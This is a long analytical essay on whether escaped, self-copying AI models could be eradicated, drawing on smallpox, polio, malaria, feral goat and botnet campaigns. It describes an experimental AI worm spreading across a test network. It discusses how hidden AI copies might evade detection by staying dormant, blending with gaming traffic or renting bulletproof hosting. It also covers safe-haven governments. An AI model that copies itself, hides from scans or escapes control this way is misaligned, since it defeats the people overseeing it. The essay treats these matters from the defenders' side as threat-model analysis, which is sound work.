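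The experiment's most important limit as evidence about adaptation is that nobody patched the machines, cleaned them or blocked the worm's messages while it was running. The worm adjusted to differences between machines, which shows that a small model can deal with unfamiliar targets, but not whether it could adapt to countermeasures.

The worm took about five days to reach half the network, much longer than worms that replay a fixed attack. Its growth was roughly linear at first and averaged about three machines a day over the whole week, so the result gives no doubling time that would apply to a larger network.

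Guan and colleagues argue that the worm has no single point of control that defenders could switch off. That is true of the design, but copies on weak devices had to send their queries to a copy of the model on a machine with a GPU, and only five of the 33 machines were designated as having one. In a real network with the same mix, defenders should be able to cut the other copies off from the model by cleaning the five GPU machines and the machine where the worm started.

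### Whether an AI could keep ahead

Conficker's authors had to send each new version to the machines it had infected, and defenders attacked the channel they used for this. A copy of an AI could change its own methods without waiting for an update. It might also do in hours what took Conficker's authors days or weeks, and try many approaches at once. If copies altered their own code or kept notes, changes that helped them survive could also spread by selection.

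However, a discovery by one copy helps the others only if they communicate. In Zhou and Freeman's experiment, later copies did better because earlier ones had left them notes. Defenders can watch or block this communication, as they did with the web addresses Conficker used. Copies that don't communicate are harder to trace, but each has to find its own way around every countermeasure.

Copies of a model are also likely to share its weaknesses. Mosquito populations contain many genetic variants, some of which may be resistant to a new poison. Exact copies of a weights file have no such variation, so a decoy that fools one copy will probably fool many. Retraining the copies to make them different would usually take more computing power than running them.

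Defenders who have the weights can look for such weaknesses in advance. They could run the model on a closed network, try a countermeasure and see how the model responds, much as researchers used Conficker's code to predict its next list of domain names. The predictions would be less reliable than those for Conficker, because a model's behaviour varies from run to run and a capable model might detect the test.

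People have beaten other opponents that plan or learn. The operators of GameOver Zeus fought back but still lost their network, and hunters eventually found even the wariest goats on Raoul Island.

Eradication depends on how long each countermeasure works compared with how long defenders take to replace it. In the earlier example, a population that doubled every three days shrank by 12 percent a day when defenders removed 30 percent of it daily. Suppose the AI finds a way round each countermeasure after 10 days, then grows unchecked until defenders introduce another. If they need four days, the population shrinks by 28 percent over each 14-day cycle, and removing 10,000 copies takes about a year instead of 73 days. If they need six days, it grows by 14 percent a cycle. At these rates, the population shrinks only if each countermeasure works for more than 1.84 times as long as defenders take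 to replace it.

### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use AI to shorten that gap. Guan and colleagues suggest using it to search an organisation's own network for weaknesses, forecast when patches will be ready and check that they work. Defenders can also rent as much hardware as they can pay for, while an escaped AI has to steal it or buy it without being noticed.

Defenders will often have the stronger model as well. If the escaped AI is an open-weight model, they can use closed models that are some months ahead of it. If it is a developer's best model, the two sides may start out equal, but the developer can then train a better one. The escaped copies would need far more computing power to train a better model than to keep running.

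A better model does not remove every delay, though. Project Glasswing has already shown that AI can find flaws much faster than people fix them. Conficker's opponents worked out its domain names quickly, but were slow to get registries around the world to block them. Piscitello points out that when the list changes every day, even a one-day wait for a court order can hold up the response. An AI could draft the request in seconds, but a judge would still have to approve it, while an attacker does not need anyone's permission.

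Defenders could therefore prepare measures that do not depend on predicting the AI's next method. For example, they could limit which machines on a network can contact each other. Guan and colleagues say that even basic barriers of this kind would have substantially restricted their worm. Controls on hardware have the same advantage, since an AI can change how it breaks into a machine much more easily than it can reduce the memory its weights need. These controls would have to be in place before the escape, because persuading owners to install them could take years.

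### Why neither slogan settles the question

Nobody has yet had to eradicate a program that can copy itself and plan, so the lack of a successful eradication is not a record of failure. The closest cases are botnets and worms with human operators, and their outcomes differ. Botnet gangs have returned after takedowns, but Conficker's creators lost their network, and the worm survived after they stopped improving it. Its survival is therefore evidence that neglected machines are hard to clean, not that intelligent opponents cannot be beaten.

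The eradication of smallpox is weak evidence that an escaped AI could be eradicated. The smallpox vaccine protected against every strain, and the virus did not evolve resistance to it before the campaign ended. WHO also coordinated the malaria campaign, in which mosquitoes became resistant to the main insecticide and the parasite to an important drug. Good planning alone therefore cannot explain why the smallpox campaign succeeded and the malaria campaign failed. Smallpox would be a much better guide to removing an escaped AI if defenders had a measure that kept working after the AI had learned about it.

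## Finding the last survivor and declaring an area clear

Even when a countermeasure keeps working, defenders still have to work out when it has finished. Eventually the searches find nothing, either because the last rat, patient or copy is gone or because the searchers keep missing it. If defenders stop too soon, the survivors may undo the whole campaign, but if they never stop, they keep spending money indefinitely, as they would on suppression.

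### Why the last few cost most

Hunters removed more than 79,000 goats from Santiago, a 585-square-kilometre island in the Galápagos, in less than four and a half years. *Bio-Economics of Large-Scale Eradication of Feral Goats From Santiago Island, Galápagos* (Cruz, Carrion and colleagues, 2009) puts the cost at about $6.1 million, a third of which was spent on the last 1,000 goats. Those goats cost an average of $2,000 each to remove, compared with about $52 for the others. *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011) reports that the final few cost more than $10,000 each.

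One reason is that a day's search costs the same however few animals are left. Another is that the survivors tend to be the animals hardest to find with the method used, as on Raoul Island. Suppose an island has 10,000 goats, 100 of which are wary. On each sweep, hunters have a 30 percent chance of finding any given ordinary goat but only a 2 percent chance of finding any given wary one. After 20 sweeps, about 75 goats are left, and 67 of them are wary. The average chance of finding a given goat on a sweep has fallen from 30 percent to 5 percent, although the hunters are working as hard as before.

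An experiment in New Zealand showed how hard it can be to catch a single animal. In November 2004, researchers put a radio collar on a wild male rat and released it on Motuhoropapa, a rat-free island of 9.5 hectares. Once it had settled, they set up 15 stations in its home range, each with a trap, a wax tag to record tooth marks and a tunnel with an ink card to record footprints. The radio signal showed that the rat stayed near the stations at night, but eight nights of trapping failed to catch it, even with extra traps baited with salmon and salami around its den. The rat later swam 400 metres to another rat-free island. The researchers caught it after 18 weeks, when they used several detection and trapping methods at once.

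This was only one rat, and others might be easier to catch. But the researchers could use its collar to decide where to put the traps, an advantage that a real campaign would lack.

Goats seek each other's company, and hunters in the Galápagos used this to find the survivors. They captured some goats, fitted them with radio collars and let them go. Each of these "Judas goats" joined any wild goats it could find, and hunters followed the signal and shot its companions. The teams sterilised some of the females and gave them hormones that kept them in heat, which attracted males. The Nature Conservancy's *Recovery* (2019) counts 213 Judas goats on Santiago.

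On Isabela, the largest island, the teams released more than 700 Judas goats. Over 465 days they checked the Judas goats 5,470 times and shot 4,524 wild goats, about three-quarters of them while they were with a Judas goat. The last wild goat in the north of the island died in December 2005. The teams left 266 Judas goats on the island to detect any goats they had missed or that somebody brought back.

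### What an empty search is worth

The detection probability is the chance that one search finds a survivor if there is one. Searchers can use it in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much more confident an empty search should make them that no survivors remain.

Let p be the chance, before any searching, that something has survived, and let d be the detection probability. If there is a survivor, the chance that n searches in a row all miss it is (1 − d)^n. If there is none, the searches are certain to find nothing. So n empty searches can come about in two ways: with a survivor, which has probability p(1 − d)^n, or without one, which has probability 1 − p. The chance that there is a survivor is the first as a share of the total:

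p(1 − d)^n / [p(1 − d)^n + (1 − p)]

If a search has a 30 percent chance of finding a survivor that is present, one empty search lowers the chance of a survivor from 50 percent to 41 percent. The table shows how many empty searches it takes to bring that chance below 1 percent.

| Detection probability | Starting chance of a survivor: 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 searches | 13 | 20 |
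| 0.05 | 47 | 90 | 133 |
| 0.01 | 239 | 458 | 676 |

The starting chance depends on how thorough the removal was. If two islands pass identical searches, but one received bait everywhere and the other had large gaps, rats are more likely to have survived on the second. The detection probability usually matters more, and it is easy to overestimate because people tend to measure it while animals are still common. In the goat example, a manager who assumed 30 percent would stop after 13 empty sweeps, but a wary goat would have a 77 percent chance of surviving all 13.

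The formula also assumes that each search has an independent chance of finding the survivor. If a team repeats the same route with the same equipment, it will probably miss the same places. Suppose any survivor has a 10 percent chance of being somewhere the search cannot reach. If the chance that there is a survivor starts at 50 percent, repeating the search can never bring it below 9 percent. Only a different method can lower it further, which may be why the researchers on the New Zealand islands succeeded when they combined several methods.

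A whole area can be much less likely to be clear than each of its parts. If managers are 95 percent sure that each of ten districts is clear, and any errors are independent, the chance that all ten are clear is about 60 percent.

Waiting can make survivors easier to find, because they breed. If each rat has a 5 percent chance of being found, a search will probably miss a single rat but has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one of 20. A common rule for animal pests is therefore to wait for two years without a detection before declaring an area clear. On South Georgia, the team finished baiting in 2015 and declared the island clear in 2018, after a survey with sniffer dogs and devices that record tooth marks.

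### When to stop

Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal eradication*, treat the decision to stop as a question of cost, since nobody can be completely sure that a weed is gone. Their rule is to stop when this total is lowest:

cost of searching + (chance that something survives × cost of stopping too soon)

Each extra year of searching raises the first part and lowers the second. Another year is worth paying for only if it lowers the second part by more than the year costs.

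In *When to declare successful eradication of an invasive predator*, Rout, Kirkwood and colleagues applied the rule to foxes on Phillip Island in Australia, where mainly foxes had reduced little penguins from ten colonies to one. They estimated that about 11 foxes remained in mid-2012, and asked how long managers should continue if they saw no more. The programme cost about AU$160,000 a year. Stopping too soon would mean repeating six years of work, which would cost AU$960,000. Another year is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of surviving foxes by more than about 17 percentage points.

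The best time to stop was after three years without a fox, even though there would still be a 31 percent chance that some remained. The AU$960,000 covers only the cost of repeating the work. It leaves out harm to tourism and to the island's wildlife, including its penguins, and Rout and colleagues accept that managers might reasonably continue for longer. If stopping too soon cost 100 times as much as a year of searching, it could be best to wait for as many as nine years without a fox. They also warn that years of trapping and baiting leave the wariest foxes, so their estimates of success may be too optimistic.

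How long to keep searching also depends heavily on how researchers estimate the chance of survival. For bitterweed, an invasive plant, Regan and colleagues' method gave a stopping point of three years without a sighting. Rout and McCarthy (2008), in *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species*, used the same data but estimated the chance of survival from the dates of past sightings, and got 11 years.

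### How officials certify absence

The international rules for diseases are simpler. For smallpox, a country with active surveillance had to go at least two years without a case. *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, says that the two-year period was arbitrary and that experts adopted it in 1967 without much discussion. Experience later supported it. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers found outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after they thought transmission had stopped, but none close to two years after.

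WHO also wanted people outside the campaign to check the result, because governments were going to stop vaccinating based on it. It appointed commissions of experts independent of both the countries they inspected and WHO itself, which might seem to have an interest in declaring success. The commissions visited 79 countries, according to *Smallpox*, a review of the disease's history. In India, inspectors looked for children with facial scars, which would have revealed unreported outbreaks. They examined about 275,000 preschool children in 1977 and found none with pockmarks.

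These checks could work because smallpox was almost always visible in the people who spread it. Infections without symptoms were rare and did not lead to further cases, and the virus did not lie dormant in people who had recovered. A country with no visible cases therefore had no transmission.

Officials chose a goal they could verify, so certification did not cover virus in laboratories. Some experts had wanted eradication to include destroying every stock, but that would have meant checking every laboratory freezer in the world, which *Smallpox and Its Eradication* calls "impracticable and unenforceable".

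Guinea worm needs a longer wait, because the worm takes 10 to 14 months to appear after infection. WHO's *Dracunculiasis (Guinea-worm disease)* (2025) explains that a country must report no cases for 14 months before WHO considers transmission interrupted. The country must then keep searching for at least three more years without finding an infected person or animal. WHO's *Certifying eradication of dracunculiasis* adds that every country must be certified before the disease counts as eradicated, including countries that have never had it.

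A period without cases is good evidence that a disease is gone only if people would have reported a case. Health programmes therefore pay rewards for confirmed Guinea worms and check how many people know about them. *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)* (Hopkins, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2025, 99 percent of people surveyed in Ethiopia's monitored areas knew of the rewards, compared with 55 percent in Chad's. In 2024, laboratories received 41 specimens from people and confirmed 20 as Guinea worm. The false alarms are reassuring because they suggest that people report anything that might be a worm.

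Officials don't certify places they cannot search. Sudan has not found a case since 2002 but remains uncertified because of fighting and insecurity. The parasite can also return after certification. WHO certified Cameroon in 2007, ten years after its last reported case, but infections turned up near the border with Chad in 2019. Cameroon was slow to restart its campaign, and the parasite became established again. In the first half of 2025, the country reported 398 infected animals, more than the rest of the world combined.

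Polio is much harder to rule out than smallpox. *Descriptive epidemiology of poliomyelitis cases due to wild poliovirus type 1* reports that less than 1 percent of infections cause paralysis, and most of the others cause no symptoms. Even at 1 percent, there would be a 37 percent chance that 100 infections paralysed nobody. Health workers therefore also test sewage for the virus.

In September 2015, WHO removed Nigeria from its list of polio-endemic countries, about 14 months after the last known case of wild polio there. In August 2016, health workers found new cases in Borno, a northeastern state where an insurgency had kept them out of many areas. The virus was closely related to a strain last seen there in 2011, so it had probably spread undetected for about five years. *Global Polio Eradication* lists Nigeria as endemic again for 2016, along with Afghanistan and Pakistan (Bahl, Bhatnagar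 and colleagues, 2018).

Taking Nigeria off the list did not amount to certification, which requires at least three years without wild virus under sensitive surveillance (Kew, Cochi and colleagues, 2014, *Possible Eradication of Wild Poliovirus Type 3*). But three years would not have been long enough in Borno either. The lack of anyone looking was a bigger problem than the waiting period, since surveillance that covers most of a country may have no chance of finding a virus in the part it misses.

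### Looking for a hidden AI

There is no agreed test for whether a hidden copy of an AI remains, and no estimate of how likely a search is to find one. Without that estimate, defenders cannot tell whether 13 searches that find nothing, or even 458, are enough to declare an area clear.

Defenders could roughly estimate their probability of detecting a copy by planting harmless copies on test machines and counting how many the searchers find. If the searchers found 30 out of 100, the detection probability would be about 0.3 for copies that behaved like the planted ones, but a real copy might hide better. A more realistic exercise would let the defenders' own copy of the model choose where to hide on a closed network, although it might recognize the test.

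A search could look for the power a copy uses, the traffic it sends or the payments for its hardware. The table uses the earlier figures for a frontier model and a small one.

| Signal | Model with 5 trillion parameters | Model with about 26 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Power use | More than 20 kilowatts for the GPUs | A few hundred watts on a gaming computer, about as much as a game |
| Traffic for each new copy | 2.5 terabytes | 13 gigabytes, less than many game downloads |
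| Payments for rented GPUs | $1,900 to $3,100 a day | $24 to $48 a day |

All these signals are strong for the frontier model. For the small model, the first two look like somebody playing or downloading a game, and the third looks like an ordinary customer's bill. On a stolen machine there is no bill. A copy that has stopped spreading sends no weights, and the commands and notes it exchanges with other machines may amount to a few kilobytes, less than one photograph.

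Waiting would make a population that was still growing easier to detect. At the doubling time used earlier, one missed copy would become about 1,000 in a month. Even if a search had only a 5 percent chance of finding each copy, it would almost certainly find some. A few months of empty searches would therefore be good evidence that nothing was spreading at that rate on the machines the searches covered.

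Goats and viruses can be hard to find, but a copy of an escaped AI could also stay quiet on purpose until the search was over, which would defeat this approach. Suppose a daily scan has a 30 percent chance of detecting a copy that is running, but the copy runs on only one day in 30, chosen at random. Each scan then has a 1 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance that a copy survives starts at 50 percent, it would take 458 empty scans, or about 15 months, to bring that chance below 1 percent. If the copy did not run at all, scans for activity would never find it.

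Regan and colleagues' rule would not solve this problem. When a search has no chance of finding what remains, repeating it does not lower the risk, so searchers following the rule would stop however much damage a survivor could do. Stopping for that reason would justify trying a different method rather than declaring success.

An equivalent of the Judas goat might work if the copies communicated. Defenders could leave a captured copy running and trace others through the machines it contacted. They would have to stop it from making new copies, much as the Galápagos teams sterilised some of their goats. This method would miss copies that never contacted each other, and might miss copies that suspected one of them was being watched.

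Certifying the whole internet would be even harder than certifying one network. If 1,000 companies were each 99 percent sure that their machines were clear, and their errors were independent, the chance that all were right would be about 1 in 23,000. The companies would also need outside inspectors, because a developer whose model had escaped would have a stronger interest in announcing success than WHO had with smallpox.

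Officials could make a narrower claim, as they did with smallpox, and certify only that no unauthorised copies are running and spreading. That claim would not cover stored or paused copies, so monitoring would have to continue after certification, as it does for Guinea worm.

If copies reappeared, investigators would want to know whether they had missed one or somebody had released the model again. People put goats back on cleared Galápagos islands at least nine times after 2000. In 2009, three years after officials declared Santiago free of goats, somebody brought in six more. Park staff could recognise new goats by the colour of their coats or from fishermen's reports. Investigators couldn't tell identical copies of a weights file apart, so they would have to rely on records of how each one arrived.

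## Safe havens and governments that do not cooperate

A safe haven is a territory whose authorities cannot or will not help to remove the agent. A single safe haven can prevent eradication, even if the agent is removed everywhere else. Borno, in Nigeria, was a safe haven for polio while insurgents kept health workers out of much of the state. Outside inspectors can check a country's networks for escaped AI only if its government lets them in.

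### The weakest link

Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the result depends on the country that does the least. *Global Disease Eradication* (Barrett, 2003) models it with the vaccination threshold used earlier, 1 − 1/R. The disease disappears only if the country with the lowest coverage reaches the threshold, and extra vaccination elsewhere cannot make up for a shortfall there. Countries that have eliminated the disease have to keep vaccinating in case it returns, until the last country succeeds and they can all stop.

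Whether governments will do this out of self-interest depends on who gains and when. Barrett (2004), in *Eradication versus control*, distinguishes four situations.

| Situation | What eradication would take |
|---|---|
| Eradication would cost the world more than it saves | It is not worth attempting, and control is the better policy |
| Every country gains by eliminating the disease, whatever the others do | Each country acts alone |
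| Every country gains by eliminating the disease, but only if all the others do too | Each country needs assurance that the others will do it |
| The last country loses by eliminating the disease, although the world gains | The others have to pay or put pressure on the last country |

To illustrate the last situation, suppose eliminating the disease would cost the last infected country $500 million once and save it $10 million a year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, that permanent saving is worth $333 million today, so the country would lose $167 million by eliminating the disease. If the other countries could then save $1 billion a year on vaccination, worth $33 billion today, they could easily afford to cover that loss.

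The last country with the disease can also have less reason to eliminate it as the campaign advances. When its neighbours vaccinate more people, fewer infections cross the border, and the country becomes safer without doing anything. It may also have more urgent problems, as in Klepac and colleagues' example of Ethiopia, where famine was a much bigger problem than the mild form of smallpox then circulating.

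Smallpox eradication repaid its cost many times over. Barrett estimates the benefit at about $1.35 billion a year, from about $100 million in international funding. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the ratio of benefits to costs is about 450 to 1. The countries where smallpox was endemic spent another $200 million, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, and including that money lowers the ratio to about 150 to 1. Barrett's 2003 paper put it at about 90 to 1.

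Eradicating smallpox saved the United States about $150 million a year on vaccination, so it would have gained far more than it spent even if it had paid the whole international cost. India gained about as much, mostly from avoided infections, and elimination cost it only about $17 million extra. Nobody had to persuade India that the goal was worthwhile, but it needed help because it had tried to eliminate the disease by itself and failed for lack of technical and managerial expertise.

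Even so, the campaign nearly ran out of money. WHO's members approved its first budget by only two votes, and for seven years all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) suggests that governments held back hoping others would pay. The benefits were also spread so widely within each country that nobody had a strong reason to lobby for them. The paper concludes that success was not inevitable, although in theory self-interest should have been enough.

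### The odds of unanimity

If 190 states each cooperate with a probability of 0.99, and decide independently, the chance that all of them cooperate is 0.99^190, or about 0.15. For that chance to reach 0.5, each state's probability of cooperating would have to be more than 0.996.

States do not decide independently, which can raise the chance that all of them cooperate. Suppose the major powers have an even chance of agreeing on a campaign, and each state cooperates with probability 0.999 if they agree and 0.981 if they don't. The average is still 0.99, but the chance that every state cooperates rises to about 0.43.

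Aid and pressure work best when it is clear which states might not cooperate. If 171 states are certain to cooperate and the other 19 each have a probability of 0.9, the average is again 0.99, and the chance that all 190 cooperate is about 0.14. A campaign that raised the probability for each of those 19 to 0.99 would increase that chance to 0.83.

Which states need to cooperate depends on the hardware the escaped model requires. If only 20 countries had data centres that could run an escaped frontier model, and each had a 0.99 chance of cooperating, the chance that all 20 would cooperate would be 0.82. For a small model that runs on gaming computers, every country would need to cooperate.

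### Polio

When Barrett wrote in 2004, the organisers of the polio campaign expected to reach zero cases by about 2005. He thought the weakest link might be Kano, a state in northern Nigeria.

The Nigerian state of Kano and several neighbouring states suspended polio vaccination in 2003, after religious and political leaders claimed that the vaccine contained HIV or would make girls infertile. Many people in Kano already distrusted foreign medicine because children had died there in 1996 during a drug trial by the American company Pfizer. Nigeria's federal government supported the campaign but could not make the states take part. Kano resumed vaccination in mid-2004, using vaccine from Indonesia, another country with a large Muslim population.

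The boycott lasted about a year and involved only part of Nigeria, but by the time it ended, the virus was spreading widely. Nigeria's cases rose from 355 in 2003 to 782 in 2004. Over the next few years, virus from northern Nigeria reached about 20 countries where years of work had eliminated polio, including Yemen and Indonesia, which each had outbreaks of several hundred cases.

The US government gave people in Pakistan a reason to distrust vaccinators. In 2011 the CIA was trying to confirm that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad. It had a Pakistani doctor run a hepatitis B vaccination drive there as cover for collecting DNA from people in bin Laden's compound. Newspapers revealed the scheme that July. It supported an old rumour that vaccinators were spies, even though it had nothing to do with polio. In June 2012, militant commanders in Waziristan, near the Afghan border, banned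 polio vaccination until the United States stopped its drone strikes. Gunmen killed several vaccinators that December.

It is hard to say how much of the damage the CIA caused. Pakistan's polio cases fell from 198 in 2011, when the news broke, to 58 in 2012, then rose to 306 in 2014. Most of the 2014 cases were in and around areas where militants had banned vaccination. The ban seems to have mattered more than the news, and the militants said they imposed it because of drone strikes. But the CIA's use of a vaccination programme as cover made the ban easier to justify. In 2014 the White House said the CIA would no longer do this.

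In 2018, the Taliban stopped house-to-house vaccination in the parts of Afghanistan they controlled. After taking over the country in 2021, they allowed national campaigns, but vaccinators in much of the south have had to work from mosques and other fixed sites. Parents have to bring their children to these sites, and some do not.

Afghanistan and Pakistan are the only countries where wild polio is still endemic. Afghanistan had 42 cases in 2026 by late October, twice as many as in all of 2025 (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Pakistan had 31 cases in 2025 (Xinhua, *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026*, 2026) and ten in 2026 by late November, eight of them in the northwestern province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026*, 2026). The two countries' combined count for 2026 has already reached 52, the same as their total for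 all of 2025.

Afghan officials blame the country's new polio cases on the return of many refugees from Pakistan. Returning families may well have brought the virus, but it can spread only where enough children are unprotected. Xinhua's *Afghanistan records 7 new polio cases, raising 2026 total to 32* (2026) places six of the seven new cases in Kandahar and Helmand, two southern provinces where vaccinators have long had poor access.

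Pakistan had an estimated 20,000 cases a year in the early 1990s, and the campaign there has since come very close to its goal. The two governments still aim to vaccinate almost 58 million children in each round of national campaigns.

### Hosting companies that ignore the police

Online criminals can find safe havens with so-called bulletproof hosting companies, which rent out servers and promise to ignore complaints and police requests. *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) describes one, Virtualine, which advertised hosting on criminal forums for "all illegal/black hat activities". In January 2026, authorities in Germany, Canada and Australia complained to Virtualine about one customer. Prosecutors allege that the company did not enforce even its own few restrictions.

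In October 2026 the FBI seized Virtualine's main domain as part of an international operation. Virtualine also lost most of its servers, according to CNews' *Выведен из строя знаменитый «пуленепробиваемый» хостинг. Домен изъят ФБР* (2026). It is too early to know whether the company will rebuild, as the botnet gangs did.

A hosting company can refuse to cooperate and still depend on equipment in countries that do. In June 2026, Dutch authorities carried out raids over suspected violations of sanctions against Russia. BFM.ru's *VPN-сервисы испытали серьезный сбой из-за действий нидерландских властей* reports that the owners of a European data centre then switched off racks of servers without warning, disrupting several VPNs, services that hide a user's location. Switching off servers is quick, but it cuts off everyone who shares them, including the many VPN customers who are lawful.

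Foreign police have much less influence over people and servers inside Russia. The Russian constitution forbids the extradition of citizens, and Russian authorities have mostly left criminals alone if their victims are abroad. Evgeniy Bogachev, whom American prosecutors charged over GameOver Zeus in 2014, has never stood trial. In January 2022, Russia did arrest members of the ransomware gang REvil at the request of the United States, which showed that it could act when it wanted to. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the two governments' talks on cybercrime soon ended.

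Other governments have turned to sanctions, which freeze their targets' assets and forbid others to do business with them. *EU and UK sanction Russia's entire cyber ecosystem* (Stan, 2026) describes a joint package from July 2026 aimed at spies, criminals and a front company that recruited hackers from universities. The EU's list has nine Russians and four companies, according to *ЄС запровадив санкції проти низки росіян і компаній за кібератаки* (InternetUA, 2026). They include the hosting company Media Land and its owner, two alleged developers of Lumma, and a man linked to TrickBot.

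The same month, the United States sanctioned First VPN Service, which had helped ransomware gangs hide their locations. SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026) notes that European police had taken down the service's equipment in May.

Sanctions alone seem to do less than seizures. The United States sanctioned Aeza, a Russian hosting company, in 2025, but Qurium's *Sanctioned, Still Connected* reports that the supply chain behind Aeza's infrastructure survived. Sanctions work by making lawful companies refuse a customer, so they do little if some supplier is willing to keep serving that customer or does not know who the customer is.

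An escaped AI could rent servers from the same companies. They would charge more than ordinary ones, and few of them are likely to have many data-centre GPUs, although a small model would not need many.

### What a government might gain from an escaped AI

No government benefits from polio. Kano's leaders objected to the vaccine, not to eradicating the disease, and they resumed vaccination once they had a supply they trusted. But a government might want to use an escaped AI, for example to write software or break into a rival's networks.

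This would make the last country much more expensive to persuade. In the earlier example, the other countries had to pay it $167 million. If the AI were worth $100 million a year to that country indefinitely, the others would have to offer another $3.3 billion. If a better model would make the AI obsolete after two years, about $200 million more would be enough.

The temptation to keep a copy could also grow as other countries delete theirs. A government with the only remaining copy would have something its rivals lacked. Even a government that wanted the AI gone might keep a copy if it suspected others of doing so. Nobody could easily check whether a government had kept one, because the file fits on one disk.

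But a government that wants the weights may not want the AI running loose. It could copy the file, run it in a guarded data centre, and still clear the unauthorised copies from its networks. The result would resemble the situation with smallpox, which is not known to be spreading but remains in two declared government stocks. There would probably be more than two stocks of the AI, and governments might not declare them.

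A government would be most tempted to keep escaped copies of a closed model that is better than any it has. It would be less tempted by an open-weight model, which it can already download. A government might also tolerate copies because they do their damage abroad, as Russia has tolerated ransomware gangs that attack other countries.

A frontier model needs large data centres, which are few and hard to hide. A government that sheltered such a model would also need chips, spare parts and network connections. Other governments could threaten to cut these off, although a country that makes its own chips would have less to fear. If the model is small, it is more likely that the government does not know about the copies or cannot find them. Technical help would be more useful than threats in that case, as it was in India.

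A safe haven would also limit how far defenders could reduce the number of copies elsewhere. Suppose defenders are shrinking the population by 12 percent a day, as in the earlier example. If 100 new copies arrived from a safe haven every day, the population elsewhere would stop shrinking at about 850 copies. Faster removal would lower that number, but only closing off the source could bring it to zero.

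### What the United States and China have agreed

The governments that matter most for a frontier model are probably those of the United States and China, which have most of the largest AI data centres. In September 2026, after a summit in Washington between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the two countries announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War telephone hotline (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

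*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Both are very short, and neither defines an incident or requires either side to report one. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese account of the whole summit as one page with few details.

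Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in a speech on November 10 that the planned US-China channel is for rapid warnings about serious AI incidents, and that the two countries' talks will also cover how to assess advanced models before release (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

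After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement would not affect the removal of an escaped AI, because an escaped AI acts without anyone's authority.

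A warning alone could still help. If the number of copies doubled every three days, a government that heard nine days earlier would face one-eighth as many. The developer's government might hesitate to send that warning, because it would reveal that a valuable model was loose and where its rival might find a copy.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly promised to remove copies of an escaped model from its own territory, let foreign investigators examine its networks, or help trace copies in other countries. Neither has said what it would share. Defenders would want the model's weights for testing countermeasures, but an American company whose best model had escaped would be reluctant to give them to China, and a Chinese company would be just as reluctant to give its model's weights to the United States. The two governments could instead share signs of infection and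 software that detects the model, which would reveal less than the weights.

This kind of cooperation would also need some protection against misuse. A detector written by one country's intelligence service could be a good way to spy on another's data centres, and after Abbottabad governments would have reason to suspect it. Sekoia let each country decide whether to clean up PlugX. Governments could go further and let each country inspect the detector's code and run it with its own staff, though they would then have to trust one another's results.

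## When eradication is given up for permanent suppression

If one country refuses to let anyone clear its networks, other countries may have to defend themselves against an escaped AI indefinitely. Campaigns also switch to suppression when they run out of money or their method stops working. Sometimes suppression is the better choice from the start, because a failed attempt at eradication uses up money that could have kept numbers low.

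### What an attempt is worth

Suppression has two yearly costs that never end: the cost of the work, s, and the damage that remains despite it, d. Eradication saves both. Saving s + d every year for ever is worth (s + d)/r today, where r is the discount rate, the rate at which money loses value to people who have to wait for it. If the chance of success is p, eradication is worth trying when it costs less than

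p(s + d)/r

Suppose suppression costs $30 million a year (s) and the remaining damage costs $20 million a year (d), for a total of $50 million. At a discount rate of 4 percent, saving that amount every year forever is worth $1.25 billion today. If an eradication attempt has an even chance of success, it is worth spending up to $625 million on it.

This limit should be compared with the cost that eradication adds to existing spending. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* quotes D. A. Henderson, who led WHO's smallpox campaign, as saying that most countries with the disease spent little more on eradicating it than they had been spending to control it.

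The formula also assumes that success is immediate and permanent, that failure does no harm, and that s and d never change. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Most that an attempt is worth |
|---|---|
| None | $625 million |
| Success comes only after ten years | $422 million |
| Keeping the replicator out costs $10 million a year | $500 million |
| After success, it has a 5 percent chance of returning each year | $278 million |
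| A failed attempt does $100 million of lasting harm | $575 million |
| Suppression costs and damage grow by 3 percent a year | $2.5 billion |
| Suppression costs and damage shrink by 10 percent a year | $179 million |

Whether costs and damage grow or decline makes the largest difference. If they grew as fast as the discount rate forever, the formula would set no upper limit.

### Malaria

In 1955 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, approved a campaign to eradicate malaria, mainly by spraying houses with DDT. Nájera and colleagues quote a UNICEF official who called control "a primitive technique" and expected eradication to take four or five years, followed by three years of consolidation. By 1975, governments and donors had spent more than $2.5 billion, according to *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*.

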